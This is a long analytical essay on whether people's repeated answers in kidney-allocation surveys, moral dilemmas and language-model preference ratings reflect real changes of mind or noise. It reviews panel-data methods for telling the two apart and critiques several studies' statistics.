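Someone who picks A nine times in ten is unstable 10% of the time by the first measure, but gives two different answers on 18% of repeat pairs, even though her preference hasn't changed. If she is equally consistent on six separate questions and answers each twice, there is a 70% chance that at least one pair of answers differs. The reported share of people who "changed their minds" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

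People also differ from each other, which matters when converting a group's average from one measure to the other. If the group's average stability is $m$ and its variance between people is $v$, two answers from the same person differ with an average probability of about

$$2(m - m^2 - v).$$

Two groups with the same average stability can therefore have different rates of disagreement. A group in which everyone wavers a little gives more mismatched pairs than one in which a few people waver a lot and the rest never do.

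### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In two studies, Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people the same questions about kidney allocation. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who in each pair should receive the only available kidney.

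The patients in Study One differed in years of life gained, child dependants, drinking before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Those in Study Two, which was more complicated, differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, obesity and how many hours they could work after the transplant.

Most pairs were random. Two in each session were attention checks, in which the transplant would supposedly shorten one patient's life. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. They swapped the patients' left and right positions and changed the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair they had already judged.

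Only 17 of the 30 people recruited for Study One and 29 of the 82 recruited for Study Two answered all 600 questions. The researchers kept participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. They also discarded every session with a failed attention check and removed answers with extreme response times. People who answer 300 questions about kidneys are probably more conscientious than the average crowdworker, so a one-time survey of a less committed group may collect less stable answers than these studies did.

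The table shows the results for the controversial cases. The last column applies the formula above to the published averages and standard deviations, treating each person's observed stability as her true probability.

| Patients compared | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Response stability | Two answers differ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study One** (equal life gained) | | | |
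| Two past crimes v. two children and two drinks a day | 92% | 95.3% | 6% |
| One child and two drinks a day v. one past crime | 92% | 93.9% | 8% |
| Two drinks a day v. one child and two past crimes | 59% | 89.7% | 14% |
| **Study Two** (main differences only) | | | |
| 25 years gained and two dependants v. 20 years, one dependant and a longer wait | 63% | 85.8% | 20% |
| 10 years gained and one dependant v. 20 years and no dependants | 53% | 86.4% | 19% |
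| 5 years gained, normal weight and a longer wait v. 10 years, two dependants and obesity | 72% | 87.9% | 17% |

Stability on the easy cases was about 99% or higher in both studies. The researchers counted a case as controversial only if agreement was below 75%. Two cases in Study One that were meant to be controversial did not qualify, because participants chose the same patient 92% of the time. The four cases that qualified had an average instability of 10 to 14%. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18%, which is closer to the 6 to 20% in Keswani and colleagues' larger kidney study.

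Individual people varied widely around these averages. The paper's breakdown of individual scores in Study Two covers 55 people, although the rest of the analysis has 52. On each controversial case, between 15 and 23 of the 55 gave the same answer every time. Eight or nine scored below 70%, and their answers looked almost random, since nearly nine in ten people flipping a coin would also score below 70% after 20 presentations. The rest were in between. The people in each group were not always the same from case to case, and only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six repeated cases.

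Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain much of this. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice before continuing, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial cases.

### Close calls

If people change their answers because they rush, slower answers should be more stable. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by leaving out quick answers. In Study Two, average stability across all six repeated cases was 93.1% with every answer included, 92.8% for answers that took at least six seconds, and 92.1% for those that took at least nine. In Study One, average stability rose slightly, from 96.1% to 97.6%. The difference was not statistically significant in either study.

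On the controversial cases in Study Two, people took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six for their usual answer. This suggests that people hesitated when they were torn. It also means that developers can't expect to remove the instability by filtering out fast answers.

Complexity might also make choices less stable, since five differences between two patients are hard to keep in mind, but a large number of differences isn't enough by itself. One of the easy cases in Study Two also differed in all five features, and people were 99.0% stable on it. In Study One, cases with three differences were slightly less stable on average than cases with four. Six repeated cases per study are too few to rule out an effect of complexity.

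The best-supported explanation is that people change their answers when the two patients seem about equally deserving to them. The researchers used each participant's Bradley-Terry weights to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial cases in Study Two, participants with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The association remained after the researchers accounted for some participants being more stable in general.

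This is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but the test is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated cases. If she split her answers evenly on one case, the fit would tend to pull the two patients' scores together. The effect is probably modest, since most of the pairs were random, but estimating the weights without the repeated cases would give a cleaner test. The study also didn't manipulate closeness, as Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that closeness causes instability.

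A person who sees two patients as equal might switch between them without changing their principles. Participants had to choose one of the two, so they couldn't report indifference. Adding a "too close to call" option, as in Zilberstein and colleagues' survey, would help separate indifference from confusion, though a hospital would still have to choose who gets the kidney.

Developers also have trouble avoiding close calls. They can learn little about how a person trades years of life against dependants from her answers to easy questions, because almost any reasonable weights would predict those answers. They learn the most about her weights when she is close to switching from one patient to the other, but those answers are also the most likely to change when she is asked again.

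### Models of one person on different days

An allocation system would use a model of a person rather than her raw answers, so Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable such models are, as well as how often answers to repeated cases change. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, used it to predict her choice for every possible pair of patients (6,561 pairs in Study One and 5.76 million in Study Two), and counted how often the models from two of her sessions agreed. They did this with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with logistic regression.

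| Average agreement between models | Study One: random forest | Study One: logistic regression | Study Two: random forest | Study Two: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Simulated person with one fixed rule | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

The first row's figure of about one pair in five overstates how often people make a different decision on another day, because models trained on different sessions can disagree even when the person's way of deciding hasn't changed. The last row gives the result for a simulated participant who follows a strict rule without mistakes. In Study Two, the rule gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, then breaks ties by elderly dependants, life gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. The researchers gave this simulated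 participant the same questions as the real participants and trained models on the answers in the same way. Random forests from different sessions still disagreed on about 12% of pairs.

That disagreement comes from fitting models to only sixty answers, which leaves a lot of room for error in predicting millions of comparisons. If each model independently gets about 6% of its predictions wrong, two models of the same fixed rule will disagree about 12% of the time, by the same formula that applies to two noisy answers. So more than half of the roughly 20% disagreement between random forests fitted to a real person's answers could appear even if she were perfectly consistent.

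Boerstler and colleagues treat the remaining gap of seven to nine percentage points as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. This conclusion is too strong because the simulated participant has no noise. A real person with constant weights would still answer close calls differently from one session to the next, and models trained on those answers would agree less. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who wavers as much as the real participants do. If models trained on this person's answers also agreed about 80% of the time, the gap could be explained without any change in weights.

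Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only five or six percentage points more often than models of different people. The gap would probably be wider if both comparisons had used equal amounts of data. The models compared within a person were each trained on a single session, while those compared between people were trained on all of each person's sessions. The between-person models therefore had up to ten times as much data and should contain less fitting error.

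### Moral dilemmas a week apart

People also change their answers to moral questions other than kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five others. The best-known example is whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make them harder to recognise. The final sample, which excluded people who failed attention checks, was 288 people, nearly all in the UK.

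About half of all ratings changed, though many changes were small. In 14% of cases, the person moved from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% for a dilemma about a transplant to 20% for one about gas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, which is more than a slight adjustment around the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements, but only about 5% reversed three or more, so a few erratic people can't account for the result.

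The 14% measures disagreement between two answers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% instability of the hardest kidney case. The comparable estimates for the four controversial kidney cases are 14 to 20%. The dilemmas also had a middle option that the kidney survey lacked, and about another 11% of ratings moved onto or away from it. Some of those would have been reversals if people had been forced to choose a side. The two kinds of moral question seem to produce similar amounts of instability, although the dilemmas ask whether to act and the kidney questions ask which of two patients to help.

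Psychologists more often report the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which was 0.66 here, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also review retests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with general moral statements. One study found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for its five scales, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) directly compared answers to dilemmas with answers to two moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

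Psychologists often treat a correlation of 0.70 as adequate by convention, but a developer can't tell from a correlation how many decisions would change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with studies that use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. With a 14% reversal rate, about one person in seven would be classified differently the following week.

They then tested whether people had changed their answers for a reason, such as thinking more about a dilemma or discussing it with a friend. They brought participants back for a third round and kept 241 of them. If people had reasoned their way to a new view, it should have lasted. Instead, the odds that a person would reverse a judgement by the third round were about five times as high if they had already reversed it between the first two. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were no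 more likely to change. Although 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, this group accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

The first of these findings is the most informative because it is consistent with people being nearly undecided and giving different answers on different days. The self-reports are weaker evidence because people may forget or fail to notice why they changed an answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider that people may not take invented dilemmas seriously and might change their answers less often if the stakes were real.

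### Judging a language model's answers twice

Developers of language models collect far more preference data than kidney researchers do, but they rarely check whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output again in the more widely used datasets. Nobody can calculate response stability from such data, however much there is.

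*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored personal information, directly tested how often people change their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Ten people came back three days later and repeated their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

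This is lower than the figures from the kidney studies and the dilemmas, but further from random than it looks. About 18% of the judgements in the main dataset were ties, and a switch from a preference to a tie counted as disagreement. Someone who answered at random the second time, giving ties at the same rate, would have matched their earlier preference only about 41% of the time. The result is also imprecise. The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%.

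People repeated 74% of the 46 choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". This would fit with close calls being less stable, but with so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" judgements. That gives them cleaner data, but their results provide little information about cases in which users are torn.

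PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in it where the same person happened to rate two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her own pairs, although the overall rate was only 20%. Both figures can be true only if a minority of much more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, so neither figure alone describes a typical annotator well.

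Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that 25 involved content too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about, such as greetings. Another 14 involved replies that people could reasonably judge in more than one way. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. These categories are the researchers' own interpretations, and they selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so we can't infer from the proportions how common each problem is among annotators in general.

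PRISM's participants also rated up to four replies side by side in the first turn of a conversation. The same greeting may therefore have scored 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a poor one. That would make the score a bad measure of the reply on its own, but it wouldn't show that the person's taste had changed. Planned retests, like the one with ten people, avoid this problem by showing the same pair again.

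Some of the disagreement between answers can arise without any time passing. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to four models at once, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100 in the same sitting. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Guessing would have matched 25% of the time, so the two measures are clearly related. Still, a developer who repeated a survey in a different format could mistake this inconsistency for a change in preference.

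People seem to be more consistent in some judgments than in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were, and later rated the same pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This isn't directly comparable with a choice between two answers, because a small change on a scale may or may not change which answer comes out ahead. But similarity is a narrower question than which answer someone prefers, and people may find it easier to apply the same standard twice.

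People also sometimes have good reasons to change their rating of an AI's answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and collected initial and later ratings for 71 of their conversations with language models. Some participants changed their rating after running the code or trying the recipe the model had given them. Those later ratings were better informed, and counting the changes as instability would penalise people for learning whether the advice worked.

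### After two years

Most of these retests cover days or weeks, but a deployed system may use the same objective for years. Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence over a longer period. In 2023, each PRISM participant wrote two to five sentences about how an AI system should behave before rating any replies. In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned. The share of them using language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

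The researchers showed participants their old statements, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The researchers also sorted the preferences in the statements by topic. Only one topic, the wish for personalised guidance, had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as relative stability, which seems fair for broad principles. But participants saw their original statements, so the retest wasn't blind. It is easy to agree with a sensible paragraph you wrote yourself, and some people would probably have written something quite different if they had started from a blank page. Given the chance to edit their statement, 47% did. Kirk and colleagues call the average edit of about 121 characters small, but that is roughly 20 words in a text of a few sentences. Nearly two thirds of the original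 participants didn't take part in the follow-up, and they may have changed more or less than those who did.

People can consistently state the same principle and still change their choices in specific cases. Someone can believe for years that an AI should be honest and concise, yet waver over which of two honest, concise answers she prefers. Someone who always believes that dependants should count in kidney allocation may also change her choices between patients if she has no firm view on how many years of life dependants should outweigh.

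A 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, found low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Converse concluded that many respondents had answered without a settled opinion. The same could be true of people asked about kidney allocation who have never had to think about it.

The kidney results may not fully apply to the people whom a hospital would consult, because Boerstler and colleagues' participants were members of the public, mostly in the United States, with no immediate stake in who received a kidney. The people who judged the sacrificial dilemmas had nothing at stake either. The participants who compared chatbot answers at least judged replies to their own questions, though a disappointing reply would have mattered little to them. None of these studies retested transplant doctors or patients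 on the waiting list as a group. Boerstler and colleagues expect that such people might waver to a different extent and for different reasons, but it isn't clear whether they would waver more or less. A surgeon who makes these decisions regularly may have settled on a rule, or may know enough about both patients to find the choice harder.

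## Telling a change of mind from noise

If a hospital surveys its stakeholders twice, some answers will differ, and the hospital has to decide whether to retrain its system. The number of changed answers isn't enough to decide this, because a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights predicts many changed answers in close cases. Counting every changed answer as a change of mind would therefore overstate how much preferences have changed.

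A survey can also miss a real change of mind. If every question has an obviously better option, a person's weights can shift a lot without changing her answers.

### Disagreement and the time between answers

The most useful clue is whether people disagree with themselves more often when more time has passed. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability $p_s$ on one occasion and $p_t$ on a later one, and her answers are otherwise independent. The probability that the two answers differ is

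$$p_s(1-p_t) + p_t(1-p_s) = p_s(1-p_s) + p_t(1-p_t) + (p_s-p_t)^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are the noise on each occasion, and the last is the drift in her preference between the two occasions. If her preference stays the same, the last term is zero, and her answers disagree as often after an hour as after a year. If her preference keeps moving in one direction, the last term grows with the interval.

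Suppose someone picks A 80% of the time. If researchers ask her twice in one afternoon, her answers differ with probability 0.16 + 0.16, or 32%. If she still picks A 80% of the time six months later, answers given six months apart also differ with probability 32%. If she has come to pick A only 20% of the time, that probability rises to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36, or 68%.

Researchers need to ask stakeholders the same questions again after at least two different intervals, preferably including one of a few minutes. Disagreement between a person's answers over the short interval measures noise, and any extra disagreement over the long one may be a change of mind.

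Greater disagreement over a longer interval may also have causes other than a change of mind. People who remember their answers from ten minutes ago will repeat them, which makes the short interval look too consistent. Moods can last for a day or a week, so answers can agree within a session and differ between sessions although nothing lasting has changed. Disagreement caused by moods should level off once the interval is longer than the mood, whereas drift would keep adding to it. The amount of noise can also change. Participants answer more randomly when they are tired, which looks like drift, and less randomly as they become more decisive, which can hide real drift.

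### What opinion panels show

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and attributed unstable answers to people who had no real opinions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) blamed the surveys instead. He estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer categories would produce, and concluded that this vagueness explained nearly all of the instability. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* describes the debate as long-standing and still central to several fields.

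Both accounts treat most changed answers as fluctuation. If Achen is right, a developer who averages a person's answers to several versions of a question gets closer to that person's real preference. If Converse is right, the person may have no opinion to measure, however precise the average is.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that researchers can't distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation by interviewing people only twice. They can with three or five interviews, and according to Zaller and Feldman's summary of such studies, almost all the instability in answers to political questions is random.

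Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, express the two possibilities as equations. In an active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t.$$

In a settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline $U$, and each influence wears off before the next interview:

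$$y_t = U + v_t.$$

Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 people in three annual surveys whether a kidney should go to a parent or to a childless patient who would live longer. In a settled population, half the people pick the parent with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and these probabilities never change. In an updating population, everyone reports their current view accurately, but 32% switch views between consecutive surveys.

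| | Settled | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| First and second answers differ | 32% | 32% |
| Second and third answers differ | 32% | 32% |
| First and third answers differ | 32% | 44% |
| People who left the parent in the second survey and return in the third | 50% | 32% |

Two surveys can't distinguish the populations, but a third can, because changes persist only in the updating population. In the settled population, a person who has given each answer once is equally likely to belong to either half, so her third answer could be either one.

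Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, summarise the earlier test as a prediction of the third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and $\phi$ is the share of the weight on the more recent of the two. A $\phi$ near 0.5 suggests settled dispositions, since both earlier answers are equally informative about a fixed baseline. A $\phi$ near 1 suggests updating, since the second answer already contains any useful information from the first. In the two invented populations, $\phi$ is exactly 0.5 and 1.

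Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large US survey of attitudes and behaviour, using panels from between 2006 and 2014. Answers to about 40% of the questions showed no updating, and answers to most of the others showed only weak signs of it. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour such as church attendance than in private attitudes.

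Their second paper used a different statistical method, which fits all three answers instead of predicting only the last. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, it favoured settled dispositions in 71% and updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every panel, including whether there was a gun in the home. The gun result is reassuring evidence that the method detects lasting change, because a gun stays in a home until somebody gets rid of it.

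These results are easy to overstate. Someone who answers almost at random around a fixed baseline counts as having a settled disposition, even without a firm opinion. The methods can detect whether anyone is updating but can't measure how many people are, so they may miss a small minority with new and lasting views. A few years may also be too short to observe lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, cites growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

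The statistical model also affects how much of the variation in people's answers is counted as noise and how much as real change. A popular model assumes that each state depends only on the one before it. Long warns in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* that when this assumption is false, the model can underestimate how reliable the answers are and overestimate how stable people are.

Based on the panels, a developer can still sensibly assume by default that a changed answer won't last. But adults have usually come across the topics in the General Social Survey many times before an interviewer asks about them. Most have never considered how many years of life a dependent child is worth, and may form a view while taking a survey that asks about it.

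### A larger kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani and colleagues, is the largest attempt to find out whether this happens with kidney allocation. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 1,227 remained, and the analysis covers the 404 of them who completed at least three valid sessions. Of these, 318 completed at least four and 132 completed all five. The 404 are fewer than a third of the people who started, and they were probably more patient than the rest.

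Each session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 pairs of patients. The patients differed in eight features:

- number of child dependants
- years of life gained from the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- expected weekly working hours after the transplant
- the chance that the body would reject the kidney

Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled. In the two easiest pairs, most features favoured the same patient. In two others, two features favoured one patient and two favoured the other. In one of these, the first patient was obese and had no children, no past crimes and no drinking habit. The second had a normal weight, three children, two past crimes and a daily drink. The patients were otherwise identical. In the two hardest pairs,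 all eight features differed, and some favoured each patient.

The researchers calculated each person's response stability on these six pairs. They also fitted a logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The model stability between two sessions is

$$MS = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}},$$

where $p_{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree and $p_{exp}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.6.

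Keswani and colleagues found, as Boerstler and colleagues had, that people's choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. They estimated each person's weights without using the repeated pairs, which removes the circularity in the earlier test. They also found lower stability among people whose choices drew on more features, and a modest link between instability and slower answers. They conclude that instability isn't just random noise, because it is associated with how difficult people find a case and how they decide. The link with difficulty can't support that conclusion, because a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights and purely random errors predicts the same link.

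Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, as expected if preferences drift, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions accounts for just 1 to 2% of the variation in the ranks. The result is statistically significant, but each person who finished all five sessions contributes ten pairs of sessions, and those pairs aren't independent. The longest intervals also come only from people who stayed to the end.

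The repeated pairs allow a simpler test that needs no fitted models. Because participants judged each pair twice per session, the researchers could compare how often answers changed after a few minutes, two days and a week. Their response stability score pools all these answers, so it can't show whether changes become more common over time.

### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues suspected that participants were changing in different ways and to different degrees. They split the participants into four groups, first at the median of average response stability and again at the median of model stability summed over consecutive sessions.

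| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, starting from a more complex model |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many features used throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large changes in the weights, or random answers |

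The explanations rest largely on how many features each person seemed to use. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a session's feature importances,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} a_k \ln a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance. Someone who considers only life-years gained has an entropy of 0, while someone who gives all eight features equal importance has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19. It stayed high in both groups with unstable answers, and it was highest among the people who were unstable on both measures.

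A median split labels half the participants unstable no matter how stable they are. Even if all 404 had been equally consistent, chance differences in their answers would still have divided them into two groups of about the same size. "Unstable" here means less stable than the median participant, so a hospital can't use the group sizes to estimate what share of its stakeholders change their minds.

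Another problem is that the summed model stability depends on how many sessions a person completed. Five sessions give four consecutive pairs to add up, but three sessions give only two. As the formula stands, a person with three sessions and perfect agreement scores 2, the same as a person with five sessions and an average agreement of 0.5. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some people may count as unstable because they missed sessions.

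Response stability and model stability also partly measure the same thing, and their correlation is 0.65. A person who answers close calls inconsistently will have lower response stability, and models fitted to those answers will also disagree. Even a perfectly consistent person wouldn't reach a model stability of 1. In Boerstler and colleagues' simulation, logistic models of a person with one fixed rule agreed on about 90% of pairs, which would be a model stability of about 0.8 if chance agreement were 50%. The patients in that simulation had only four or five features, and estimating eight weights from the same 60 answers probably adds more error.

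The evidence that the least stable group changed its priorities is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report that "model shift", the running total of squared changes in feature importance from one session to the next, rose steeply over the sessions in this group, with a correlation of 0.74. This total can't fall, so it would also rise for a person with fixed weights and noisy estimates. If the estimation error has variance $\sigma^2$ in each session, each step adds $2\sigma^2$ on average, so the total after four steps averages $8\sigma^2$. With fixed weights, the squared distance between the first and last sessions would average only $2\sigma^2$, however many sessions there were. That distance would be a better test of drift, because on average it grows only if the weights change.

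High entropy is also ambiguous, because someone who often clicks at random gets small fitted weights scattered across all eight features and so appears to use a complex rule. The least stable group also answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models, and Keswani and colleagues accept that its members may have answered more randomly.

### Fatigue or a settled view

The falling entropy among people with stable answers is probably the study's best sign of a systematic change, since noise alone gives no reason to expect people to use fewer features each time. It is less clear what changed. Participants judged up to 300 pairs for $12 an hour, and some may have looked only at life-years gained to finish sooner. But someone who has judged 200 pairs may also have worked out that life-years are what matters to her.

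Keswani and colleagues consider both fatigue and learning as possible causes and say that the choices alone can't show which is responsible. If the cause is fatigue, the early sessions are the better guide to a person's values, and if it is learning, the later ones are. Whether a lasting change should count is both a moral and a statistical question.

Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. In both groups with stable answers, people tended to rate more features as important than their choices reflected. Fatigue could explain this, since tired people may ignore features they still think are relevant. But people may also not know how few features they use, and the differences between the groups were only borderline significant.

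A break would be more informative, because tired participants should go back to using more features after a month's rest, while people who had settled on a simpler rule should keep it. Researchers could also compare the start and end of each session, since fatigue should build up over 60 questions and partly disappear by the next session.

### Prediction errors

A developer may care more about how badly changes of mind affect a trained model than about why people change. Keswani and colleagues trained two neural networks on each participant's answers, one based on the Bradley-Terry model and one ordinary classifier, and tested them on held-out answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of the pooled answers of all participants.

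The Bradley-Terry network's error rate for people who were unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both, and 11 points higher than for the two groups that were stable on only one. For GPT-2, the gap between the most and least stable groups was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

Noise alone could produce these gaps. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 20% of the time. So the higher error rates show that some people are harder to predict, without showing that their preferences changed.

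The researchers then applied the interval test to prediction by training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and in the fourth the increase narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$).

The rise in error was small compared with the differences between people. In the researchers' regression for Bradley-Terry networks trained on the first session, the error rate just after training is about 24% in the least stable group and 14% in the most stable. If the regression uses natural logarithms, the fitted error rises by about 4 percentage points in the least stable group and 2 in the most stable between the 10th and the 240th question after training. When the researchers trained on the second session, errors grew faster in the most stable group than in the least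 stable one, so the rise wasn't confined to unstable people.

Drift would produce this pattern, and so would growing fatigue, since tired people are harder to predict from any earlier session. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones could help separate the two. If preferences drifted, the model should do worse the further back it predicts. If people only became noisier, it should do no worse on the earliest sessions than on those just before the last.

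### People who would rather flip a coin

Some people may change their answers because the kidney surveys made them choose a patient every time. Someone who consistently thinks the choice should be left to chance can only pick arbitrarily, so her answers may change even though her view has not.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin".

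People who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. The researchers checked whether they could recover the results of forced choices from these data, either by ignoring the coin flips or by counting each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method worked, because the more popular patient received 83% of the votes when people had to choose, but 89% when the researchers ignored coin flips and 77% when they split them.

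If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Many of these people therefore leaned towards one patient but didn't think the difference justified a decision. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. Retesting the forced choices would show a stable preference, even though most of these people didn't want such a small difference to decide who gets a kidney.

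In a second study, the researchers compared five explanations for indecision. Each gives a score $S_1$ to choosing patient $i$, a matching score $S_2$ to choosing patient $j$, and a score $S_0$ to flipping the coin. The probability of response $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

In the table, $u_i$ is the person's overall score for patient $i$, $u_{n,i}$ is the part of that score due to feature $n$, and $\lambda$ is a threshold that varies from person to person. The last two columns give the number of people each explanation fitted best.

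| Flips a coin when | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are nearly equal | $u_i - u_j$ | $\lambda$ | 29 | 26 |
| The patients are very unequal | $u_i - u_j$ | $2\lvert u_i - u_j\rvert - \lambda$ | 11 | 31 |
| Both patients score low | $u_i$ | $\lambda$ | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients score high | $u_i$ | $2\min(u_i, u_j) - \lambda$ | 22 | 1 |
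| Neither is better on every feature | $\min_n (u_{n,i} - u_{n,j})$ | $\lambda$ | 0 | 2 |

A neural network with no theory of indecision fitted best for 30 people in the first group and 61 in the second, and simpler baselines fitted best for the rest.

The first row shows most clearly how a stable attitude can produce unstable answers. Suppose a person's scores differ by 0.2 and her threshold is 3. She flips the coin 91% of the time, and if researchers ask her twice, her answers differ about 17% of the time. If the coin is removed and she picks at random whenever she would have flipped it, her answers differ half the time, although nothing about her has changed.

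Near-equality is the usual explanation for indecision, and it was the most successful of the five explanations when people could flip a coin. But it fitted best for only 29 of 106 people, and another 22 seemed reluctant to choose when both patients had a strong claim. These counts are rough because the researchers fitted each person's model to just 20 answers. In the forced-choice group, the first two explanations fitted equally well, although they make opposite assumptions about when people are undecided. Forced choices apparently contain too little information to show why someone hesitates.

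The study did not retest participants, so it can't show whether they would ask for a coin flip again on another day. Repeating a survey that includes the coin-flip option would test this. If someone alternates between patients when forced to choose but consistently asks for a coin flip when she can, her preference is stable and the forced-choice survey gave her no way to express it.

### Asking for reasons

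A person's choices show that they have switched, but not why. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, therefore interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Participants imagined that they sat on a hospital committee and said which patient features should count. They then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the cases that had produced unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

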